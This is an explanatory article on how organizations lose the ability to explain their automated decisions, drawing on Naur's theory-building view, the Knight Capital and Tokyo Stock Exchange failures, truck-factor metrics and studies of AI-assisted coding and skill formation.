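# How to Detect That an Organization Can No Longer Explain Its Own Automated Decisions

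## What it means for an organization to explain its automated decisions

In an automated decision, software applies rules or a statistical model to decide, or largely determine, what happens to a person, a payment or a trade. Examples include calculating a pension, declining a loan and sending an order to a stock exchange. Companies have used simple versions for decades, as Gregor, Wong and colleagues note in *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Australian government agencies began using them in 2001, and about 275 public bodies in the state of New South Wales reported using such systems in 2023, according to Government News in *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*.

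Software cannot appear before a tribunal, so legislators usually make a person legally responsible for its decisions. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal statutes, describes the standard clause, under which a decision the system produces counts as the decision of the responsible minister, the head of the department or, where the agency is a separate legal entity, the agency. A minister named in such a clause is answerable for every refusal the system issues, even if they have never seen its code.

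To answer for its automated decisions, an organization needs institutional comprehension, which is the ability to state its system's rules, justify them, explain any single decision and predict the effect of a change. Loss of comprehension means that the organization no longer has this ability, or never had it, while the system keeps making decisions.

Most debate about explaining automated decisions has concerned what the affected person is told. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), argues that explanations matter just as much inside the organization. In large decision systems, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply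 the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the rest, both to check their work and to coordinate with them. If those explanations stop, whoever writes to the affected person cannot explain the decision.

### Written rules and learned models

In a rule-based system, people write every condition. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, an Australian guide for agencies, gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. For a learned statistical model, developers instead choose a set of past cases and an outcome to predict. A training procedure then finds the formula that connects them, and often no one can read that formula.

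European law makes a similar distinction. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) that, under a recital in the EU's AI Act, the definition of an AI system should exclude systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A benefits calculator that programmers wrote entirely by hand would fall outside the definition, no matter how few people still understand it.

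An organization that uses a learned model can still explain a great deal about its decisions, although the step from the facts to the score is hard to explain. According to Strandburg, it can say which parts of the decision are automatic, what outcome the model predicts and what that outcome stands in for, which facts go in, and how officials should combine the score with everything else they know. Developers can also record where the training data came from and how they tested the model.

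That gap can hide serious mistakes. Strandburg retells a medical case in which researchers built two models to sort pneumonia patients by risk, one opaque and the other less accurate but readable. When the researchers read the second model, they found that it scored patients with asthma as low risk. These patients are in great danger, but their recorded outcomes were good because hospitals had routinely put them in intensive care. The doctors and data scientists on the project could have foreseen the problem but didn't. The opaque model presumably had the same flaw, even though it had done very well on its validation tests.

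### One refusal and four abilities

In an invented case, an agency pays a winter heating allowance to anyone whose "average monthly income", as the statute puts it, is below 1,400 euros. Ines Holm, whose employer pays her 1,200 euros every four weeks, applies in January. The system refuses her at once, and the letter gives the reason as "income above the limit".

Someone at the agency should be able to state the rule precisely enough for an outsider to work through it by hand and get the system's answer. The code adds up all wages with a payment date in the three calendar months before the application and divides by three. Holm was paid 1,200 euros on each of 1 October, 29 October, 26 November and 24 December, which makes 4,800 euros, or 1,600 a month. "We refuse people over the limit" doesn't explain the refusal, because Holm's thirteen payments a year come to 15,600 euros, or 1,300 a month,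 which is under the limit. Had Holm applied in February, the system would have counted only three payments and granted the allowance.

Australia's Freedom of Information Act gives people in Holm's position some protection. An unpublished rule must not prejudice a person who could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it, as Holm could have by waiting a month. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the country's information commissioner, the OAIC, expects agencies to publish the rules their automated systems apply, but an agency can only publish a rule that someone there can state.

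The agency must also explain what entitles it to count wages by payment date. The statute contains no such instruction. A regulation might, and the agency could then cite it. But a programmer may have chosen payment dates years ago because the payroll data contained no others, which would leave the agency with no authority to cite. (A lender would cite a business purpose instead, such as fewer defaults.) Traceability means having a documented link from the law to the code. Strandburg explains that United States federal agencies ordinarily have to identify their legal authority when they propose a regulation, and to explain later changes to it. A programmer's coding choice can bypass that procedure and still determine who gets paid.

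Explaining Holm's own case requires the four payments as the system received them in January and the version of the rule in force that day. Rebuilding a past decision from such records is called reconstruction. If the payroll feed has since overwritten its old entries, an officer may be able to describe how the system treats people in general but not to show what it did to her.

Last, suppose the minister wants wages counted by the weeks worked. Before the change goes live, the agency should know roughly how many applicants will gain and whether anyone will lose. It should also know what else uses the same average. Perhaps the program that recovers overpayments does, and would start sending debt notices to households that received the allowance properly last winter.

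An organization can have some of these abilities and lack others. An appeals officer may be able to redo Holm's arithmetic from the screen but not know where the payment dates came from. The policy unit may know the statute and every regulation but be wrong about what the code does. A data team with a learned model can forecast the effects of a new version reasonably well by running last year's applications through it and counting the changed outcomes, even if nobody on the team can state the rule. An agency can employ everyone it needs and still fail to give Holm a full answer if the officer, the policy unit and the programmers never share what they know.

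### Complexity, secrecy and error

An agency can lose track of a rule as simple as Holm's, which fits in one sentence. People often blame loss of comprehension on the complexity of modern models, and some models are too complex for anyone to understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because of the number of connections and weights. Even so, a bank with a very complex model can keep careful track of everything on Strandburg's list.

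Automated systems can be too complex to inspect even without machine learning. Strandburg uses a definition of inscrutability from the scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, which covers rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". A hand-written benefits program could meet that definition after forty years of amendments.

Secrecy depends on who has access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to distinguish models too complex for anyone to understand from models closed only to people without proprietary access. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, is the standard example of a closed model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method but let judges keep using its scores, provided the scores came with written warnings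 and were never the deciding factor. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the barrier was purely legal, because any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access.

Disclosure ends secrecy, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) says it also helps decision-makers better answer regulators and the people affected. That is true only if the organization has an explanation to disclose. If Holm's agency published its source code, the public would learn about the payment dates but not the reason for them. Secrecy and the inability to explain overlap in one case. A court or agency that buys a closed tool is itself an outsider, so the vendor's secrecy leaves it unable to explain its own decisions.

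Making an error is also different from being unable to explain a decision. Suppose a clerk had typed the limit as 1,040 instead of 1,400. Agency staff who understand the system would find the mistake soon after the first complaints, list the people it affected and pay them. A system that nobody understands can also, at least in principle, give correct answers for years, so a low error rate is weak evidence that anyone could explain the decisions.

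### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

The best-known account of what programmers know, and of how an organization loses that knowledge, is *Programming as Theory Building* by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person has a theory of an activity when she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

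According to Naur, a programmer who holds the theory of a program has three kinds of knowledge that go beyond the documents. She can explain which aspect of the world each part of the program handles. She can justify why each part is the way it is. She can also respond sensibly to a demand for change because she sees how it resembles what the program already does.

Most of the argument depends on that last point. Naur held that nobody can reduce the recognition of such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognizing a face or a tune. Someone who understands Newton's mechanics, for example, not only knows the equation for force but also sees that it applies to both pendulums and planets. If Naur is right, a manual cannot convey that skill.

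He offered two cases. In one, a team wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a second team set out to extend it for a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second team had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and the right to ask the first team for advice. In several major instances, it still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first team saw the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first team's advice, the original structure was still visible, but their many additions had made it useless.

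The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked with it for years. They relied almost entirely on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites kept running into problems despite having full documentation and guidance, and the fault-finders solved those problems easily.

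Two anecdotes are not enough to support Naur's claim that it is "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone. The weaker claim, that documents tend to leave out the reasons, has some experimental support. *Reusing processes and documenting processes* reviews studies in which programmers documented code that someone else had written. They mostly described what the instructions did and did not ask why the author had chosen that solution. At Holm's agency, a document of that kind would record that the program sums wages by payment date, but not the reason for doing so.

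*Knowledge as Code* (2026) replies to Naur by reversing his position. It argues that AI coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so a program's theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect, run and verify it. They cannot do that with a theory in somebody's head. This is a good argument for two of the four abilities, because code is the most reliable statement of what the system does, and running a modified copy is a good way to see what a change would do. It helps much less with authority. The payment-date rule looks the same in code whether a regulation required it or a programmer found it convenient, unless somebody recorded the reason.

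Naur's account has a related gap. He thought every justification rests in the end on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge. That may satisfy a colleague who asks about a compiler's design, but a tribunal hearing Holm's appeal would want to see the regulation behind the decision.

### Why the loss is hard to see

An organization therefore needs both people and records to understand its automated decisions. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) extends Naur's idea from the single programmer to the team, which needs a "shared living theory" to keep a system alive. But even a team with a perfect theory of its system needs a record to know which payments the system received on a given day in January.

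An organization can also lose the ability to explain a decision while keeping every log, model version and approval, if the people who knew how to fit those records together are gone. Tallam (2026) describes this in *The Khipu Problem*, named after the knotted cords of the Inca, which survive although the institution that read them does not. Tallam wants institutions to preserve enough for a later reader to reconstruct a decision "without relying on tacit local memory". Naur would have thought that hopeless for the reasons behind a design, but it looks achievable for a single payment decision if someone decides in advance what to keep.

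None of this shows while the system runs normally. A program can apply the payment-date rule ten thousand times a day without anyone being able to state it. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, and he noted that a dead program may still produce useful results. The death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently, and an appeal or audit can also expose it. Comprehension debt, the share of a system's behaviour that no current maintainer can explain, can therefore grow unnoticed in a year with few appeals and no changes.

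The people in charge of a system are poor judges of how well they understand it. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026), an essay on safety-critical engineering, describes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system in detail until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Thick documentation makes this worse, because reviewers can mistake a coherent document for their own grasp of the subject. For Bloomfield, understanding is the ability to use what one knows to reason, explain, predict and act, and having documentation doesn't prove that ability. Managers will usually say yes if asked whether the agency understands its system, so it is more informative to give them Holm's file and ask them to explain the 1,600.

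## Old code and departed staff: Knight Capital and other trading systems

In 2011 compliance staff at the brokerage Knight Capital Americas reviewed the controls on its automated trading and concluded that they met the requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier began sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight built up unwanted positions that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

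### How a retired function came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of the firm's trading platform and split them into "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded for each parent order and stop sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers as dormant code, which a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) could still activate.

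In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg, and the defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

Knight then wrote code to take part in a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one, where the flag would still activate Power Peg. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

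At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a SMARS error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran 212 customer orders through Power Peg and kept sending child orders for each of them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. The router sent millions of orders, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

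Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but the account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, so whoever was watching had to know it already. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

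### Lost knowledge and poor deployment

The missed server was a deployment error. As the SEC points out, a simple double-check could have caught it, even if everyone at Knight had forgotten what Power Peg was. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) called this error and the 2005 change the two "critical technology missteps". *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on the finance blog jrvarma.in, ranks the 2005 change as the biggest failure and the missed server as perhaps the least serious. That ranking seems right, because on a server without Power Peg, a missing update would probably have disrupted little more than some orders for the new program.

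The 2005 change is the best evidence of lost knowledge, because Knight altered shared code without working out what else depended on it. Predicting the effect of a change is one of the four abilities that make up institutional comprehension. Still, the programmers may have known that Power Peg used the counter and thought it didn't matter for a retired function. The SEC established that nobody ran a test, which fits either explanation. The SEC's order names no departed staff, so it doesn't show that the people who understood Power Peg had left by 2012.

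Reusing the flag was a risky design choice, because a new flag would not have activated anything on the eighth server. But it doesn't show that Knight had forgotten Power Peg. Whoever planned the 2012 update knew the flag had once activated Power Peg, since the plan was to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate the new code instead. They presumably didn't know that Power Peg had been defective since 2005.

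The removal of the new code is the clearest evidence that the people in charge that morning could not explain their system. Undoing an update is a sensible first response when software misbehaves right after it, but it helps only if the older version is safe. Anyone who knew what the flag did on a server without the new code would have known that removing the code would spread the problem. Power Peg had appeared in the emails an hour and a half earlier, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault.

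Some controls work even when nobody understands the system. The SEC criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS, its order router, with those entering it. In response, jrvarma.in argues that code called only by other code doesn't normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a password at every step. But the earlier checks at Knight examined the parent orders, which were correct. The error arose inside the router, so only a check on its output could have caught it. Such a check would have limited the loss, although Knight would still have had to find out why the router was sending the orders.

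### Tokyo: a manual for an older machine

Documentation, the usual remedy for forgetting, can be wrong. On 1 October 2020 the Tokyo Stock Exchange suspended trading for a full day, for the first time since it went all-electronic in 1999, according to China Daily (2020). Outside directors of its parent, Japan Exchange Group, explained the cause in an *Investigation Report* (2020) based on facts the two companies supplied.

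At 7:04 that morning, a memory card failed in one of a pair of storage devices used by the trading system. The other device should have taken over within 30 seconds. The takeover depended on a setting called "On Panic", which engineers had set to False. According to the manual, False prevented only an immediate takeover in response to a distress message from the failing device, and the healthy device would still take over 15 seconds after the other stopped communicating.

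An older model had worked that way. The manufacturer had since changed the device so that, under False, no takeover happened if a distress message arrived before the silence. It also changed the factory setting to True, but it did not update its description of what False did. Fujitsu, the exchange's contractor, copied that description into its manual.

Fujitsu's engineers kept the setting at False when they built the second generation of the trading system, launched in 2015, and the third, launched in 2019. It had caused no trouble before and agreed with the manual. Exchange staff reviewed the design using the same manual. Before launch, Fujitsu and the exchange successfully tested a takeover by cutting the signal between the devices. They never tested what happened when a device sent a distress message first.

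After several failed attempts, engineers forced the takeover by hand at 9:26. Meanwhile, the exchange could not use its ordinary or emergency functions to halt trading, because both needed files on the failed storage, so staff cut the brokers' network connections instead.

This case is less direct than Knight because the faulty setting controlled a storage device, not a rule about trades, but it is good evidence about documentation. The directors mainly blamed Fujitsu, and to a certain extent the exchange, which they said should have demanded a test of the actual setting. The organization lost track of its system even though nobody had to leave. Counting the people familiar with the setting would not have revealed the problem to an auditor, because there were several and they all believed the same incorrect sentence.

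### Counting who knows the code

Organizations that worry about departing staff often use the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a system's files with no one who knows them. The name refers to those people being hit by a truck, and some authors call it the "bus factor".

A widely used method comes from Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. It uses the version history, the log that records who changed each file and when. For every file, the method gives each person who has changed it an authorship score:

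score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other systems. The method then divides each score by the highest score for that file. A person counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and her original score is at least 3.293.

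If one programmer creates a file and changes it ten times, and a colleague then changes it twenty times, the creator scores 5.05 and the colleague 5.80. The creator's score is 87% of the colleague's, so both count as authors. The formula doesn't include dates, so the creator would count as an author even if she made her last change in 2009.

After assigning authors to every file, the algorithm removes the person who is an author of the most files and counts one departure. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Imagine that the heating-allowance program at Ines Holm's agency has ten files. Marta is the only author of six, Jonas of three and Priya of one. Removing Marta leaves four files with an author, fewer than half, so the truck factor is 1. If Jonas took over one of Marta's files, her departure would leave exactly half the files with an author. The algorithm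 would then remove Jonas too, and the truck factor would be 2.

So a single file can double the result, and the algorithm weights all files equally. If Priya's one file contained the payment-date rule that made Holm lose her allowance, the truck factor would not show that the agency depended on Priya to explain the rule.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forty-five projects had a truck factor of 1 and 42 had a truck factor of 2, together 65% of the total. Linux had the highest, at 57. The results depend heavily on which files one includes. Excluding the thousands of contributed installation recipes from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, lowered its truck factor from 250 to 2.

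The researchers then asked developers whether the results were right. In 84% of the clear answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found their project's main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed said others could take over, and two projects had already survived the loss of their only key author. A developer on one of them credited comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

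That is somewhat reassuring for open-source projects, since anyone may read and adopt their code. A brokerage or benefits agency can't expect outsiders who already know its code to volunteer, so a low truck factor is probably more worrying there. Avelino and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to closed systems.

### Newer versions of the measure

In some of the projects Avelino and colleagues surveyed, developers rejected the list of main authors because someone else had since taken over. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) uses a newer score based partly on how long ago a person last changed a file, how many lines she added and how large the file is. A year without touching the file lowers her score by about 1.15 points, roughly three times what she gains from having created it. The next nine years lower it by only about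 0.45 more.

Looking at parts of a system separately makes a bigger difference. *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 large open-source projects using a related measure, the smallest number of people who wrote at least half of the current lines. That number was nine for the text editor Emacs as a whole, but one for the scripts that configure and build it. Across all the projects, a single person had written at least half of the lines in 87% of the files and 82% of the folders, and in 97% of the folders that nobody had changed for five years. This suggests that code left unchanged for years, which may still run every day, will often have only one main author.

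Auditors must also avoid counting the same person twice. Programmers often appear in version histories under several names or email addresses, which makes knowledge look more widely shared than it is. When *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) merged such duplicates across a large archive of public code, the measured share of projects that depended on one developer rose from 90% to 96%. Within a firm, checking names and addresses against a staff list should remove most duplicates.

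Version histories also miss people who learn about code without changing it. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) added records of code reviews and meetings to the calculation. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, the results were slightly closer to what the engineers reported than those from Avelino's method. A breakdown by folder is probably more useful to an auditor than that small improvement, and it is easy to get with the free tool from *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024), which shows which files and subsystems are at risk and simulates departures.

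### Files that lose their authors

The truck factor concerns future departures. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues measured the knowledge that projects had already lost. They assumed that the last person to change a line is the one who knows it. They called a file abandoned once people who had left were the last to change at least 90% of its lines, and counted newly abandoned files each quarter.

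Researchers borrowed two statistics that banking analysts use to estimate unusually large losses, and applied them to abandoned files. "Knowledge at risk" is the smallest number of files lost in any of the worst 5% of quarters, and "expected shortfall" is the average number lost in those quarters. In a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, an average of 209 files were abandoned per quarter. Knowledge at risk was 642 files, and expected shortfall was 797, nearly four times the overall quarterly average.

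The Avaya figures cover only eight quarters, so the estimate for the worst 5% comes from a curve fitted to very few points. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, most of them with longer histories. Expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the average, so a manager who plans for the average quarter will be badly unprepared for some others.

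Nassif and Robillard also found that abandoned files often stay abandoned. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of them were still abandoned two years later, because nobody had deleted them or worked on them enough to count as knowing them. In five projects, more than half were. Ordinary turnover can be enough for an organization to accumulate code that nobody knows.

Departures that cause large losses of knowledge may be rarer than the truck factor implies. When Rigby and colleagues simulated random departures, the losses were larger than the real ones, possibly because people who have written a lot of code are less likely to leave. A company that lays off a whole team could still lose several of these people at once. The researchers also tried to predict who would take over a leaver's files, but their predictions were right only 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% for Google's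 Chrome browser.

Some knowledge never appears in a version history, so counting abandoned files would not reveal its loss. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research center, six of ten participants said that knowledge about past failures disappeared as developers came and went. One participant said that senior engineers didn't have time to write down what they knew.

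### Editing is not understanding

These measures mostly treat a change to the code as evidence that whoever made it understands the code. The 2005 change at Knight is a counterexample. Avelino's formula would give whoever moved the counter a higher authorship score for the edit that broke Power Peg, and Rigby's definition would count that person as the one who knew the changed lines.

In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a reviewer at It Will Never Work in Theory doubted that file changes show who knows what, but had no better measure to offer. The doubt is hard to settle because researchers have rarely tested people on code they wrote themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found no such test among the 95 experiments covered by a review of code comprehension research. Studies of how developers forget code have a similar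 weakness. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) notes that one of the main results comes from a survey, so it shows only how familiar developers feel with a file. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that, with old enough code, "even the original author will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes".

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that authorship was always an imperfect sign of understanding and that AI-written code has made it useless. Wheeler would instead check whether people can predict the system's behavior on inputs they haven't seen, find where a change must go, and work out the reason for a design decision. These are close to the abilities that Holm's agency needed. Wheeler acknowledges that nobody has a way to measure them continuously across a whole system and team. An auditor can still test a few people on a few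 components, and would learn more from that than from adjusting the authorship formula again.

It is also unclear how well authorship measures predict failures. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) studied which changes caused outages at Meta. They considered code authors' expertise among many other factors, but the most important predictors in their model of risky files were the number of earlier outages, whether the file belonged to the core code, and its length. Holding back changes to the parts of the code that Meta's own experts had listed as most important would have caught 38% of the outages. The model would have caught 56% while holding back the same number of changes.

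Spreading the work among more people is not always safer either. Pilone and colleagues describe research at Microsoft that found more faults in modules with many minor contributors, though a later study of seven open-source projects found no significant link after controlling for module size. A file with a single expert author may work well until she leaves. The truck factor measures how exposed an organization is to departures, but not whether the remaining staff could explain a decision.

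### What an auditor could have counted at Knight in 2011

Nobody has published a truck factor for SMARS, and even a high one would not have ruled out a problem in a part of the code as small as Power Peg. An auditor in 2011 would have done better to count simpler things.

One measure is the amount of dormant code that can still be triggered. The auditor lists the functions installed on the live servers, picks out those that have not run for a year, and checks whether any flag or setting can activate them. Power Peg had been idle for eight years. For each function that can be activated, the auditor then checks whether any code it uses has changed since its last test. Power Peg would have failed this check from 2005 onward. The method works even if no one on staff remembers what a function was for.

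The auditor could also have asked who was responsible for each component and whether that person still worked there. The SEC does not record who, if anyone, was responsible for Power Peg, but it found that Knight could not produce a complete list of its systems. A description drafted in September 2011 left out a trading group that generated a large share of the firm's orders. Another trading desk was missing until July 2012, although it had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Staff had to spend significant time correcting the description before they could evaluate any controls, and an auditor could have recorded that time too.

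For automated messages, the auditor lists every type of warning the systems send, who must read it and what that person must do, then counts the types that no one is assigned to read. A 2011 audit would have found no one assigned to read the type of email that Knight's staff ignored on 1 August 2012, assuming the system already sent such emails in 2011.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. An auditor could count how many accidents in the incident file led anyone to check a second system. Knight's own review that year mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, an approach that could not reveal a missing control or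 a forgotten function.

These are leading indicators, measurable signs that appear before a failure does harm, but they are easy to pick out with hindsight. The SEC's order gives no figures for how many other brokers had dormant code or unread alerts in 2011 and never suffered for it, so an auditor could not have used the counts to estimate how likely a disaster was. Knight could still have used them to decide what to repair. The repair itself needed care, because Knight was deleting Power Peg when the function came back. An auditor who recommends removing dormant code should ask for proof that it is gone from each server.

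## Code written by AI that no one on staff has worked out

Knight Capital had once employed a programmer who understood Power Peg, because someone had to write it. An organization that installs AI-written code may never have had such a person. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes an Amazon product for which thousands of AI agents wrote every line of code. The research group Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor delivered work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The staff may still have understood all of it, since people can often read code faster than they can write it, but they no longer had to understand it to produce it.

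Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes two ways in which AI-written code adds to comprehension debt, which he calls epistemological debt.

### Knowledge that never formed and knowledge that went out of date

Ginac uses the term "non-construction" for cases where a maintainer who has no theory of the system, in Naur's sense, hands a change to an AI tool and never forms one. In his example, an engineer new to a system pastes an error report into a model and installs the patch it returns. When the patch fails, the engineer pastes in the new error, and this can go on for dozens of rounds. Even if the last patch works, the engineer can't explain why. Seniority doesn't prevent this, because a programmer with twenty years' experience who joined the project last month doesn't know the system either.

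The second is divergence, in which a maintainer's theory of the system stays intact while the system changes. Ginac imagines an engineer who built the retry logic of a payment service three years ago and still knows it better than anyone. If a payment request gets no answer, the service sends it again. Each request carries an identifier, called an idempotency key, which a check uses to recognize repeats and avoid charging the customer twice.

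Over six months, AI-generated changes rework the retry code. The engineer reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. She first looks at the check she designed and finds it working as intended. One of the changes had moved the point where the service creates the key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and her check treats the retry as a new payment.

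She still understands the old system correctly, but the system has changed. An auditor who counted departures would find nothing wrong, and the truck factor would look healthy. If a colleague had moved the key by hand, she could have been misled just as badly, but at least one person would have worked out the change.

A check on the output could have limited the damage even if no one understood the cause, as with Knight's router. Ginac recommends software that generates many inputs and tests whether a stated rule always holds. Here the rule would be that no purchase is charged twice, however many retries it needs.

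Ginac also argues that the two problems make each other harder to fix. Newcomers used to learn a system by working through changes alongside people who knew it. If the experienced engineers now hand their changes to AI too, they have less to teach. This is plausible, but he leaves open whether the combined loss is larger than the two losses added together.

Inattention is a separate problem from these two. An engineer who understands the current system may still approve a bad change because she is tired or trusts the tool too much. To tell the difference, Ginac would tell the maintainer to verify the code. If she then finds the fault, her attention had lapsed, but if she still misses it, she has no current theory to apply.

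This test could go wrong in both directions. Ginac notes that instructions to verify don't eliminate lapses among experienced operators, so someone who fails after the reminder may simply be overloaded. And if the payment engineer had a free afternoon, she might read all the changed code, bring her knowledge up to date and find the moved key. The tester would then record an attention problem she never had. Ginac's second comparison looks more reliable. The tester gives the same person faults in code she worked out herself and faults in code that changed without her. Tiredness should make her miss more faults in both kinds of code, but divergence only in the second.

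### Experiments and practitioners' accounts

There is better evidence for non-construction than for divergence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

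Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Its exact size is slightly unclear because Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

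The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. People with AI also reported learning less, so they were at least partly aware of the problem.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, at 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and scored 65% in 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have chosen the more effective approaches.

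Spending an hour with an unfamiliar library is also very different from maintaining a benefits system for years. The experiment shows that people can produce working code without learning much about it, but it didn't measure how much of a real system its maintainers fail to understand. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, because someone who delegates a whole task doesn't have to think about what to ask.

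Ginac's evidence about experienced engineers comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's design. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had sped them up. METR didn't test whether they understood the code, so the trial isn't direct evidence about divergence, as Ginac acknowledges.

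The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. Many developers had refused to work without AI or held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the real gain was likely larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers the next spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR treats that figure with caution because of the earlier misjudgments. None of this later work measured understanding either.

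*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, selected from 135 candidates and written mostly by individual practitioners. They describe code that works and passes its tests while the team's understanding of it falls behind. They also report that reviews get shallower and that engineers start to avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does.

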